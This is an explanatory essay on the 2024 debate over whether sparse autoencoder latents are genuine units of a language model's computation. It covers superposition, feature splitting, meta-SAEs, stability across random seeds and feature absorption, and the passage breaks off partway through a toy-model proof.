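# Are sparse autoencoder latents real units of a model's computation? The Alignment Forum debate of summer 2024

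## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what it would mean for its latents to be real units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the entries track something a person can name, such as text in Arabic or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This made SAEs the leading method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by how their parts work. Between July and September 2024, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI alignment, debated whether the language model itself computes with these entries, or whether they are a readable redescription whose details depend as much on the SAE's training as on the model.

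### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use a lot, that vector has 768 entries. A typical entry, or neuron, responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

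So researchers moved from neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation is then a sum, x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

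Linearity here refers only to the step from features to activation, so the features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on how one defines the features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (linear classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples) distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained instead to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

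A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more than d features. Superposition is the hypothesis that the network represents the extra features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, a two-dimensional plane can hold three features along arrows of length one that point 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so each looks half as strong as it is. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most text. But it prevents anyone from reading the features directly off the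 neurons, and it leaves more unknown feature strengths than there are numbers to solve for them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Let x be an activation with d entries. The SAE has m hidden units, with m usually much larger than d, and works in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_dec from the activation, projects the result onto m encoder directions (the rows of W_enc), adds a bias to each, and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). Most of the m numbers in the resulting vector f are zero. The decoder multiplies each of its columns by the matching number in f, sums them, and adds b_dec back. Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone*, describes the columns as a dictionary of candidate feature directions and says the hidden vector f determines which are active and how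 strongly.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over a great many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Alone it would be useless, because with 2d hidden units the SAE could copy x perfectly by giving each neuron one unit for its positive values and one for its negative values. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the hidden units, so it encourages the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to reconstruction. SAE builders commonly fix the decoder columns at length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

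The penalty also distorts the hidden units' values. Suppose a feature is present at strength a and one hidden unit points exactly along it. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the unit's value f is always too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the encoder because of side effects of this penalty in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. More important for the debate, neither term in the loss refers to human concepts or to what the language model does with x afterwards. If the hidden units turn out to be meaningful, or to be the model's own variables, that is a discovery about the model, because the loss doesn't require either.

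### Latents, features and real units

Each hidden unit of an SAE is a latent. A feature is a concept or variable that the model is thought to represent, and a latent may or may not match one. Many papers use "feature" for both. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* that this is sloppy at best, and at worst assumes that latents match features, which is the question under debate. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

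Suppose a small SAE has a latent that fires only on text about dogs. This latent is monosemantic because the inputs that activate it share one recognisable meaning. If a larger SAE trained on the same activations has separate latents for greyhounds, poodles and sheepdogs in place of the dog latent, researchers call this feature splitting. The greyhound latent is atomic if it does not break down into simpler meaningful parts, but it might instead be a compound of "dog" and something else. If there is one complete list of atomic features that stays the same whatever the size of the SAE, its members are canonical units.

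A latent can be monosemantic without being a unit of the model's computation. Lee and colleagues separate claims about how a representation forms from claims about how the model uses it. Showing that a linear map can read the feature off the activation is enough to support a claim about formation, but a claim about use needs an intervention that changes the representation and tests whether the model's output changes as expected from the feature. Texts on which a latent fires strongly are evidence only for claims about formation. If latents are the model's own variables in the fullest sense, they should also be canonical, since it is hard to see how those variables could depend on the size of an SAE trained later.

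### Why it mattered in the summer of 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic published SAEs of up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One latent fired on the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up pushed the model's text towards the bridge. The Anthropic team speculated that the model might have orders of magnitude more features. On 31 July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and hoped that outsiders would use it on problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set of SAEs had until then limited this research outside industry. Much of the field's talent and money was going into finding more latents, so it mattered in practice whether a longer list of latents meant a better understanding of the model.

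### Smith's premises

Smith, who had worked on Gemma Scope, took this up two days later, on 2 August, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, writing in a personal capacity. The essay pulls apart claims that SAE work tended to run together:

- Superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Smith has no quarrel with this.
- The weak linear representation hypothesis: networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. (Smith's word for such a direction is "atom", which carries no promise that it is atomic in the sense above.)
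- The strong linear representation hypothesis: networks represent all, or the vast majority, of the features they use as directions.
- The monosemanticity assumption: each of these directions has a single meaning, which a person can grasp without studying the rest of the model.

The strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption are logically independent. A model might compute entirely with directions, many of which mean nothing to a human reader. It might also compute with variables that are all intelligible but stored in a more complicated format than directions.

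Only the two together imply that a large enough catalogue of latents is a complete description of the model. Without the strong hypothesis, some of the computation happens outside anything in the catalogue. Without monosemanticity, the catalogue may be complete, but a person can't read all of it. (Even with both, the SAE still has to find the right directions, which is a further assumption and not a small one.)

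The combination matters because of a proposal known as enumerative safety, which would list all of a model's features, check each one, and declare the model safe if none is dangerous. Smith finds versions of it in *Toy Models of Superposition* and in later Anthropic writing. The proposal fails if dangerous behaviour can arise from something the list omits or from an entry nobody understands. The weak hypothesis is enough for someone who only wants to find examples of worrying representations.

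### Nine shapes, a loop counter and a game of chess

Smith first questions what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of breeds. A bigger SAE does not settle this, because with enough latents it could assign one to every data point. Well before that, it may start to memorise combinations. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. These six directions describe everything the model does, but a large SAE could learn nine latents, one for each pairing, such as "blue square".

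The nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each input has strength one in both. The six-latent dictionary activates two latents at strength 1 and incurs a penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary activates one latent at strength √2 and incurs about 1.41λ, for an equally good reconstruction. Every latent in this worse dictionary is monosemantic, so inspecting the latents would not reveal a problem. The example is consistent with the strong hypothesis, since each colour and each shape does have its own direction. But it shows that "the SAE's latents are those directions" does not follow from "the model computes with directions", so even a firm believer in linear representations would need separate grounds for the claim about latents.

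The loop counter example concerns monosemanticity instead. A program that repeats a step keeps a count of the repetitions, which has a definite function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model held such a count along a clean direction and an SAE gave it a latent, a researcher reading the texts that activate the latent might well see no common theme and mark it as uninterpretable. Understanding the latent would require understanding the procedure that uses the count. Smith says it would be surprising if language models had no such counters within a single pass, because that would mean they are limited to shallow computations, but does not claim to have found any.

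Smith's own work on Pythia, a family of small open models, provides a milder case. In circuits that handle relative clauses, certain latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural. But judging by the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, the same latents seemed to represent something more specific. Smith concludes, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that a latent's meaning is its use in the network and may vary from one circuit to another. Smith made this observation in passing, and it is not a controlled result, but a method based on top-activating texts would miss this kind of discrepancy.

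The deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His essay "Styles of Mental Representation" attacks the assumption that a system which knows something must contain an explicit token of that knowledge, like a formula in a spreadsheet cell. If a chess player finds a legal move by consulting a mental board, the player still has to work out which moves are legal on that board, which is more or less the original problem. The chain of inner representations must eventually end in machinery that behaves correctly without consulting another representation. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A collection of circuits and heuristics could contain tacit knowledge of how a knight moves without having any feature that represents the rule.

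Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. If it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A, the reasons for that preference may not be recorded anywhere in the system, even though a variable recording the decision surely exists. Similarly, many animals behave so as to maximise their reproductive fitness, through a large number of separate habits, without representing that goal anywhere. Inspecting every feature of a system could therefore fail to reveal a goal that the system reliably pursues and that its inspectors would want to know about.

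AlphaZero's search is ordinary code wrapped around a neural network, so the example shows that tacit computation is possible, not that trained networks such as language models do much of it. Smith says nearly as much in a footnote, and would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Still, the possibility undermines a common argument that many more features must remain for a bigger SAE to find, since models can recite facts for which no SAE had yet produced a latent. That argument holds only if a model needs a direction for a fact in order to recite it.

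### Does anyone hold the strong hypothesis, and can it fail?

The essay's criticism is limited. Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported, worked on SAEs professionally and expected them to remain useful. However, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later reported a negative result when they tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Some readers were unconvinced even by the statement about the weak hypothesis. Smith replied with a weaker claim than "many features", saying it was fairly uncontroversial that one can often find networks that represent something along a direction.

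Smith's essay gives two reasons to think its target is not a straw man. First, researchers may hold subtler views, but their methods commit them to the strong picture whenever they grade latents by how readable each is in isolation, or plan to catalogue features and then check them. Second, some people do seem to believe it. Smith could not see how else to read a July 2024 diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic and colleagues. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the view had been extremely widespread though rarely spelled out, and that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

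The most useful reply came from a commenter who had just co-written a large study of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering did not work well for many concepts in that study, which the commenter took as weak evidence that the model does not represent them linearly. But the commenter also pointed out that existing techniques could not distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot understand. In both cases, researchers find a part of the model that they cannot explain. Another reader asked what experiment could distinguish the two even in principle. Smith suggested looking for a structure that plainly has a function in the computation and does not decompose into independent one-dimensional directions.

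Engels and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, an open model, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Lee and colleagues count this among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, but it is less decisive than it looks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features. People also disagree about what "linear" requires. Olah discussed the Engels result that same July in *What is a Linear Representation?*, and Smith read the note as proposing something broader than a single direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that, on a looser definition, movement around an angle can also carry meaning, as long as intensity still scales linearly.

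Smith had expected this kind of defence, by "adding a lot of epicycles", and thought the strong hypothesis at least risked being proved wrong. The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues complain, any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some" features it covers. They would replace both hypotheses with claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Most current writing is similarly modest, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) treats linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

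Another commenter expected directions on theoretical grounds, because a layer that both combines several variables and has to make decisions about them will tend to give each variable its own subspace, with a single direction across the boundary of each decision. Smith thought the question was empirical, and that the best evidence for directions was that people kept finding robust ones. But Smith also said that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that if a model has a true set of features, SAEs that are wide enough or well enough tuned should converge on it, perhaps with a visible jump in the scaling curves. As far as Smith knew in 2024, nobody had found any sign of this, even in toy models.

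## Whether latents are atomic: feature splitting, stitching and meta-SAEs

To check whether SAEs converge as they grow, researchers need several SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations, and a way to tell which latents correspond across them. Bussmann and Leask provided both in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, published on 13 July 2024, three weeks before Smith's essay.

### Adding latents from one SAE to another

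Their eight main SAEs all work on the activations entering one layer of GPT-2 small, and range from 768 latents to 98,304. The largest has less than half the reconstruction error of the smallest (1.14 against 2.72), at a similar L0. To compare two SAEs, Bussmann and Leask match each latent in the larger one to the latent in the smaller one whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents both have a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a similarity of 0.99. The larger SAE also has a latent for "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of 0.35.

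Even when the similarity is low, the smaller SAE could hold the same information in another form. So they also inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the error again. Suppose an activation contains some direction v at strength 1. If the smaller SAE misses v, adding a latent that writes v removes that part of the error. If the smaller SAE already writes v, the reconstruction now contains 2v and gets worse.

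They called a latent "novel" if its best match was at or below 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent if it was above. For the pair with 768 and 1,536 latents, the counts were:

| Latents in the larger SAE | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the reduction from training the 1,536-latent SAE instead. The reconstruction latents are more useful as replacements. Swapping them in for their counterparts usually raises the error slightly but almost always lowers L0, because fewer of these narrower latents are needed to represent the same content.

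Some of a larger SAE's latents carry information that the smaller SAE missed, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The rest split what the smaller SAE had already found. The number of latents is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model an SAE has captured.

The boundary between the two groups is blurry, since nearly a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error when added. Bussmann and Leask chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily, near the point where the effect changes sign, so part of the agreement in the table comes from that choice. They also pooled novel latents from many SAEs into a "Frankenstein" SAE, which had a lower error with 40,214 latents than the ordinary one had with 98,304. But it did so with a much higher L0 (a version with about 10,000 latents had 110 active per token, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size), and any SAE can reduce its error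 by activating more latents.

A commenter asked how the latents produced by splitting relate to each other, which can't be determined from the counts. If three latents replace one, they may be alternatives that rarely occur together, like breeds of dog. Or they may mix freely, like red, green and blue in a colour, in which case they are coordinates of one multidimensional feature and none of them is a unit by itself. Measuring how often the three fire together would distinguish the cases. The interpretability company Goodfire later built a method that decomposes activations into subspaces instead of single directions, and found that most concepts in the vision models it studied were multidimensional.

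### Running an SAE on an SAE

Some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in a smaller one, the reverse of splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that large SAEs build compounds like Smith's "blue square". For instance, when GPT-2 processes Albert Einstein's name, it presumably also represents "German", "scientist" and "famous", and a single Einstein latent can combine all three.

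The same two researchers, with Michael Pearce and others, introduced the meta-SAE on 24 August 2024 to look for such compounds. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, one direction per latent, instead of on activations. This meta-SAE has 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents. Its activation rule keeps only the largest values, so about four meta-latents are active for each direction. Its inputs contain no text, so people interpret a meta-latent by looking at which latents' directions activate it.

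The Einstein latent activates six meta-latents:

- science and scientists (0.31)
- prominent figures (0.30)
- space and astronomy (0.25)
- German names, places and words (0.21)
- electricity and energy (0.20)
- words starting with a capital E (0.19)

Einstein is not known for electricity, but relativity is a rarer topic and apparently did not get its own meta-latent. Other decompositions are also recognisable but odd. For example, the latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers describe some of their examples as slightly cherry-picked, and the most frequently active meta-latent has no clear meaning.

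Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions more systematically. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The four wrong options described random latents, so the test shows that the parts are broadly on topic, but it would not detect a decomposition that confused Einstein with Edison. The meta-SAE also explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decompositions leave out nearly half of the variation among latents.

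The team also connected this to feature splitting. They trained another meta-SAE on the decoders of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together and followed a latent for the word "talk". In the SAE with 24,576 latents, it activates one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152, seven narrower latents replace it. All those the team listed still activate the "talking" meta-latent, and most activate others too. The latent for "talk" as a noun also activates "verbs used as nouns". The one for phrases like "let's talk about" also activates "let's" and "regarding a topic". The one for "talking" as in "talking point" also activates a meta-latent for participles used as adjectives and, for no obvious reason, one for profanity.

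On this evidence, splitting adds qualifiers to a shared core, as one would expect if latents are compounds. But the team suspected that the result was neat partly because of the set-up. A broad "talk" direction appears in several of the eight SAEs, so the meta-SAE's training data contain it several times, and training strongly favors giving it its own meta-latent.

### Tokyo, where they speak French and pay in euros

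The team tested whether the model uses the parts separately by intervening on them in an informal case study of facts about Paris, Tokyo and Cairo. GPT-2 small is too weak to produce such facts reliably, so they compared the log-probabilities it assigned to candidate answers.

They first switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent, and every attribute changed to that of Paris. Then they rebuilt the Tokyo latent without three of its meta-latents (city references, names starting with T, and references to Japan) and added one of Paris's meta-latents, for features of words in Romance languages. Each cell below gives the log-probability of the Tokyo answer, then that of the Paris answer.

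| Question about Tokyo | Unedited | Latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country: Japan / France | −11.15 / −16.93 | −19.30 / −9.99 | −12.29 / −13.27 |
| Language: Japanese / French | −9.56 / −16.40 | −14.14 / −9.86 | −12.21 / −10.87 |
| Continent: Asia / Europe | −12.41 / −14.85 | −14.61 / −13.31 | −13.14 / −14.38 |
| Currency: yen / euro | −11.20 / −14.97 | −13.24 / −12.35 | −13.27 / −11.50 |

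The second edit gives Tokyo the French language and the euro but leaves it in Japan and Asia. Neither the whole Tokyo latent nor the whole Paris latent could produce this combination, so editing the parts allows control that choosing between whole latents doesn't.

This is weak evidence about how GPT-2 stores facts. Every answer in the table is very improbable. The most likely has a log probability of −9.56, or about 1 in 14,000, so the edits reorder words that the model would almost never produce. "Japan" is still more likely than "France" after the edit, but by a factor of less than three, down from about 300. The team found the successful edits by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, many of which failed, and did not check how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour. They also found no satisfying explanation for one success, in which adding a meta-latent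 for the letters "-us" moves Tokyo to France.

### Does a decomposition show that a latent is a compound?

One commenter doubted that it does, because a meta-SAE is allowed to lose information and so might find a compact summary of even an ideal dictionary by dropping rare properties. One of the team replied that a meta-SAE would find nothing in an ideal SAE, whose latents would have no structure relating them, but also doubted that such an SAE was possible or even desirable. The 55% figure clearly shows that the decoder directions do share structure. If they were unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions, sums of four meta-latents could capture only a small fraction of each.

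Latents can share structure without one being part of another, though. A model might place "Einstein" near "German" because the two are associated, without building one out of the other. The team took this distinction from the philosophy of concepts. On the containment view, a complex concept has other concepts as its parts, while on the inferential view it stands in certain privileged relations to them. If the inferential view fits latents better, they form a web with no basic units. The team leaned towards containment but did not commit to it. The Californian cities in the Android latent are easier to understand as something associated with Android than as a part of the concept.

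Another worry, which the team had checked, was that the meta-SAE added nothing to what an ordinary small SAE finds. In an SAE with 3,072 latents, those closest to the Einstein direction concern physics and mathematics, scientists, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy, almost the same list as the meta-latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. But the two methods group latents differently. When the team linked latents of the large SAE that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked those that were close to the same latent in the small SAE, only 28.92% of the links coincided.

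In the comments, the team member played down meta-SAEs, saying the point was that latents can be decomposed and that other methods would probably show this too. That seems right, and agreement between methods strengthens the main result. If the latents of a large SAE resemble sums of latents from a small one, the compound latents are not an artefact of meta-SAEs.

The meta-latents may be compounds too, because the same pressure towards sparsity shapes them. A meta-SAE with as many hidden units as there are latents would learn the latents again, and the team chose 2,304 hidden units after limited experimentation. They explicitly made no claim to have found true atoms, and did not expect to reach them by stacking more meta-SAEs.

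### Canonical units and random seeds

At ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Leask and colleagues used stitching and meta-SAEs to argue against canonical units. Smaller SAEs miss information that the novel latents in larger ones capture, but the larger SAEs' latents can be split into meta-latents, so no size seems to be both complete and atomic. The researchers repeated the stitching on two Gemma Scope SAEs and found the same pattern, though the similarity threshold between novel and reconstruction latents was about 0.4 instead of 0.7. They advise choosing an SAE's size by the task. When they used single latents to classify texts, for instance, the best size varied between datasets. They studied two fairly small models and no SAEs on the scale of Anthropic's, so a very large SAE could in principle behave differently.

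Canonical units should also be unique, and the cleanest test is to train the same SAE twice. The research group EleutherAI did this with a layer of Pythia-160m, changing only the random initialization. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the similarity between the two latents was above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions. Only about 53% of the latents were shared. When they added a third SAE, 35% of the first SAE's latents still had no match in either of the others. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so we can't infer from a latent's interpretability that it would appear in another run.

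Leask and colleagues, however, report that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs had a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. Their criterion was looser, since it used only decoder directions and let several latents share one match. Their SAEs also used the L1 penalty, while EleutherAI used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. EleutherAI cites earlier work in which L1 SAEs were quite stable, and suggests that newer designs are less stable because they are optimized more aggressively for sparsity. It is therefore too strong to say that half the latents are arbitrary in SAEs generally.

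EleutherAI also found that larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, which is harder to explain away. If there were a modest number of true features, larger SAEs should find more of them and agree more. A defender could answer that there are very many rare features and that each SAE learns a different sample of them. The latents that fired least often were indeed the most likely to be missing from the other SAEs, although many frequent ones were missing too.

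SAEs may just be bad at finding true features, so none of this shows that such features don't exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data generated from features the researchers had chosen, so the correct answer was known. The SAEs recovered 9% of those features, which makes their results weak evidence about whether a language model has a set of true features.

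### Animals and attributes

Both explanations assume that if a model has units, one dictionary could hold them all. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that this assumption can be false. His example is a model with a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", each with its own direction. These directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional space. Fifty other directions, which span the same space, represent attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, including one that predicts trouble for people with allergies when something furry is in the room. The size direction is also used for houses and economies.

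Let x be the part of the activation that lies in this space. It equals the sum of the active animal features, and it also equals the sum of the attribute features. If a dictionary contains both sets and every latent activates at its true strength, the reconstruction is 2x. Halving all the strengths corrects the sum, but then no latent has the value that the model's circuits use.

Using only the animals or only the attributes doesn't work either. If a diagram of the model includes only animals, the circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, one per animal. If it includes only attributes, each fact about elephants depends on fifty of them. Every feature in this example is a single number stored along a direction, so the strong linear representation hypothesis could be true even if no dictionary of latents matched the model's variables.

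Several commenters replied that the attributes are the true units. They argued that an elephant in this model is only the combination of grey, big and so on, so the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, and an SAE ought to learn the attributes. One of them imagined further training that teaches the model a new attribute, such as how many points an animal's name scores in Scrabble. Old circuits would still check the old set of attributes while new circuits would check a larger set, and there would be no common "elephant" for both to use.

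Bushnaq answered that an ordinary elephant direction could also shift during further training, and that calling the attributes basic doesn't make the animal circuits any easier to find. By the same reasoning one could call the neurons basic, and they are hopeless for understanding a network. The disagreement is about what makes something a unit. Only the attributes qualify if a unit is whatever can vary independently, but the animal directions also qualify if a unit is whatever some circuit reads. The second criterion seems better for explaining what a model does, since it concerns the computation.

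The example is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq called the view that real models are often like this a "current dumb guess". An earlier version, about a network that draws animals, got a different reply. A language model handles a huge number of tasks, but only a few at a time, and an SAE has a limited number of latents. It may well use fifty latents for animal attributes because it doesn't have room for a thousand animal latents. That defence works for small dictionaries but weakens as they grow, which fits the compound latents found in the larger GPT-2 SAEs.

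*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generalises the problem. An SAE trained on one layer finds features of the activations, which are patterns that describe them compactly. The features of the model are the ones its later computations use, and the activations alone may not be enough to identify them. Suppose the activations lie along a curve. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, one for each short segment, while the model uses 100 directions that are coarse in most places and fine where precision matters. Both descriptions are sparse, and only the later layers determine which one the model uses. The essay therefore recommends using information from other layers, or from the model's weights, in the decomposition from the start.

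## Feature absorption: why a latent stays silent where it should fire

The Einstein latent's direction contains some "German". When that latent fires, a separate "German" latent has less to contribute, and the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by keeping the "German" latent off. The "German" latent would then fail to fire on Einstein, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would have no reason to expect the gap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) called this feature absorption. A latent seems to track a general feature but does not fire on some of its cases, because a more specific latent carries the general feature's direction there.

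Absorption is a kind of feature splitting, but splitting is often harmless. One of the Gemma Scope SAEs has one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. A researcher who finds both can say when each will fire, and together they cover the concept. With absorption, a latent may fire on most words that start with S but not on "short", and a researcher has no similar rule for predicting when it will fire.

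### The first-letter test

To show that a latent fails to fire where it should, researchers need to know where it should fire. For most concepts nobody has a complete list of examples, but a program can check the first letter of every token in a model's vocabulary. A language model also has to learn spelling, because it receives whole tokens and not letters. The team gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked for the first letter of a new word, and the model usually answered correctly.

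For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the word's activations. They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, and usually one or two latents clearly stood out. They did this for more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. A latent's precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that start with the letter. Its recall is the share of all tokens starting with the letter that make it fire. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are.

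No SAE matched the probes. Latents in low-L0 SAEs had high precision and low recall, while those in high-L0 SAEs had low precision and high recall. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter (rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0), so tuning the sparsity doesn't solve the problem.

The probes were trained with labels for this task and the SAEs were not, so the comparison may seem unfair. Chanin and colleagues answer that a latent is interpretable only if it behaves as people would expect after looking at what activates it, and these latents do look like first-letter detectors. The model's output also depends on them. The team switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the one for another letter. With the best SAEs, this edit moved the model's answer substantially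 towards the new letter on average, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

### The word "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like the latent for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

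Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so the reconstruction of "short" contains about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the reconstructions of other S words.

The team then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. The effect vanished when they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the experiment. So the model's answer depended on the "starts with S" part of that latent and not on anything else about the word "short".

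Lee and colleagues require this kind of intervention to support a claim that a model uses a variable. The model uses the variable "starts with S" when it spells "short", but the latent that seems to represent it is off.

### Counting absorptions

To measure how common this is, the team defined an absorption rate for each letter:

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

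A token counts as a case of absorption if the probe classifies it correctly, all of the letter's main latents are silent, and a single other latent replaces them. That latent must have a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. A letter can have several main latents, because the team adds another whenever it raises the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03. The split between capital and lower-case L therefore does not count as absorption. The team chose these thresholds by inspecting cases, and reports that a fairly wide range around each would work as well.

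They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of the same test on SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. An ordinary SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.49. Its first-letter latents missed about half of the tokens that a probe could classify, and each time one specific latent fired in their place.

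The original measure probably undercounts absorption. It ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together, or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. The team suggests measuring how much of the probe direction each latent contributes, which would work at any layer but wouldn't provide causal evidence.

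The measure's need for labels is a more serious limitation. If a latent seems to track deception, researchers have no complete list of deceptive texts to check it against, yet gaps in this kind of latent are the ones they would most like to know about. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post from August 2025, tried to avoid labels by searching for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects on a later SAE. The method found plausible cases of absorption among pairs with very similar effects, but also among pairs with dissimilar ones, so the similarity score didn't distinguish absorption from other relationships between latents.

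### Why silence is cheaper

In September 2024 the evidence came from one model, one type of SAE and one task, and the team only suspected that the sparsity penalty caused absorption. The 2025 version of the paper, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, added toy models, a proof, and tests on SAEs for two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption occurred both in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty and in TopK SAEs.

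The proof concerns two features with perpendicular directions of length one. The parent f₁ ("starts with S") can occur alone, but the child f₂ ("short") occurs only together with the parent. In the main toy model, the parent occurs alone in 20% of activations and with the child in 5%. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- Latent 1 has the encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and the decoder direction f₁.
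- Latent 2 has the encoder direction f₂ and the decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

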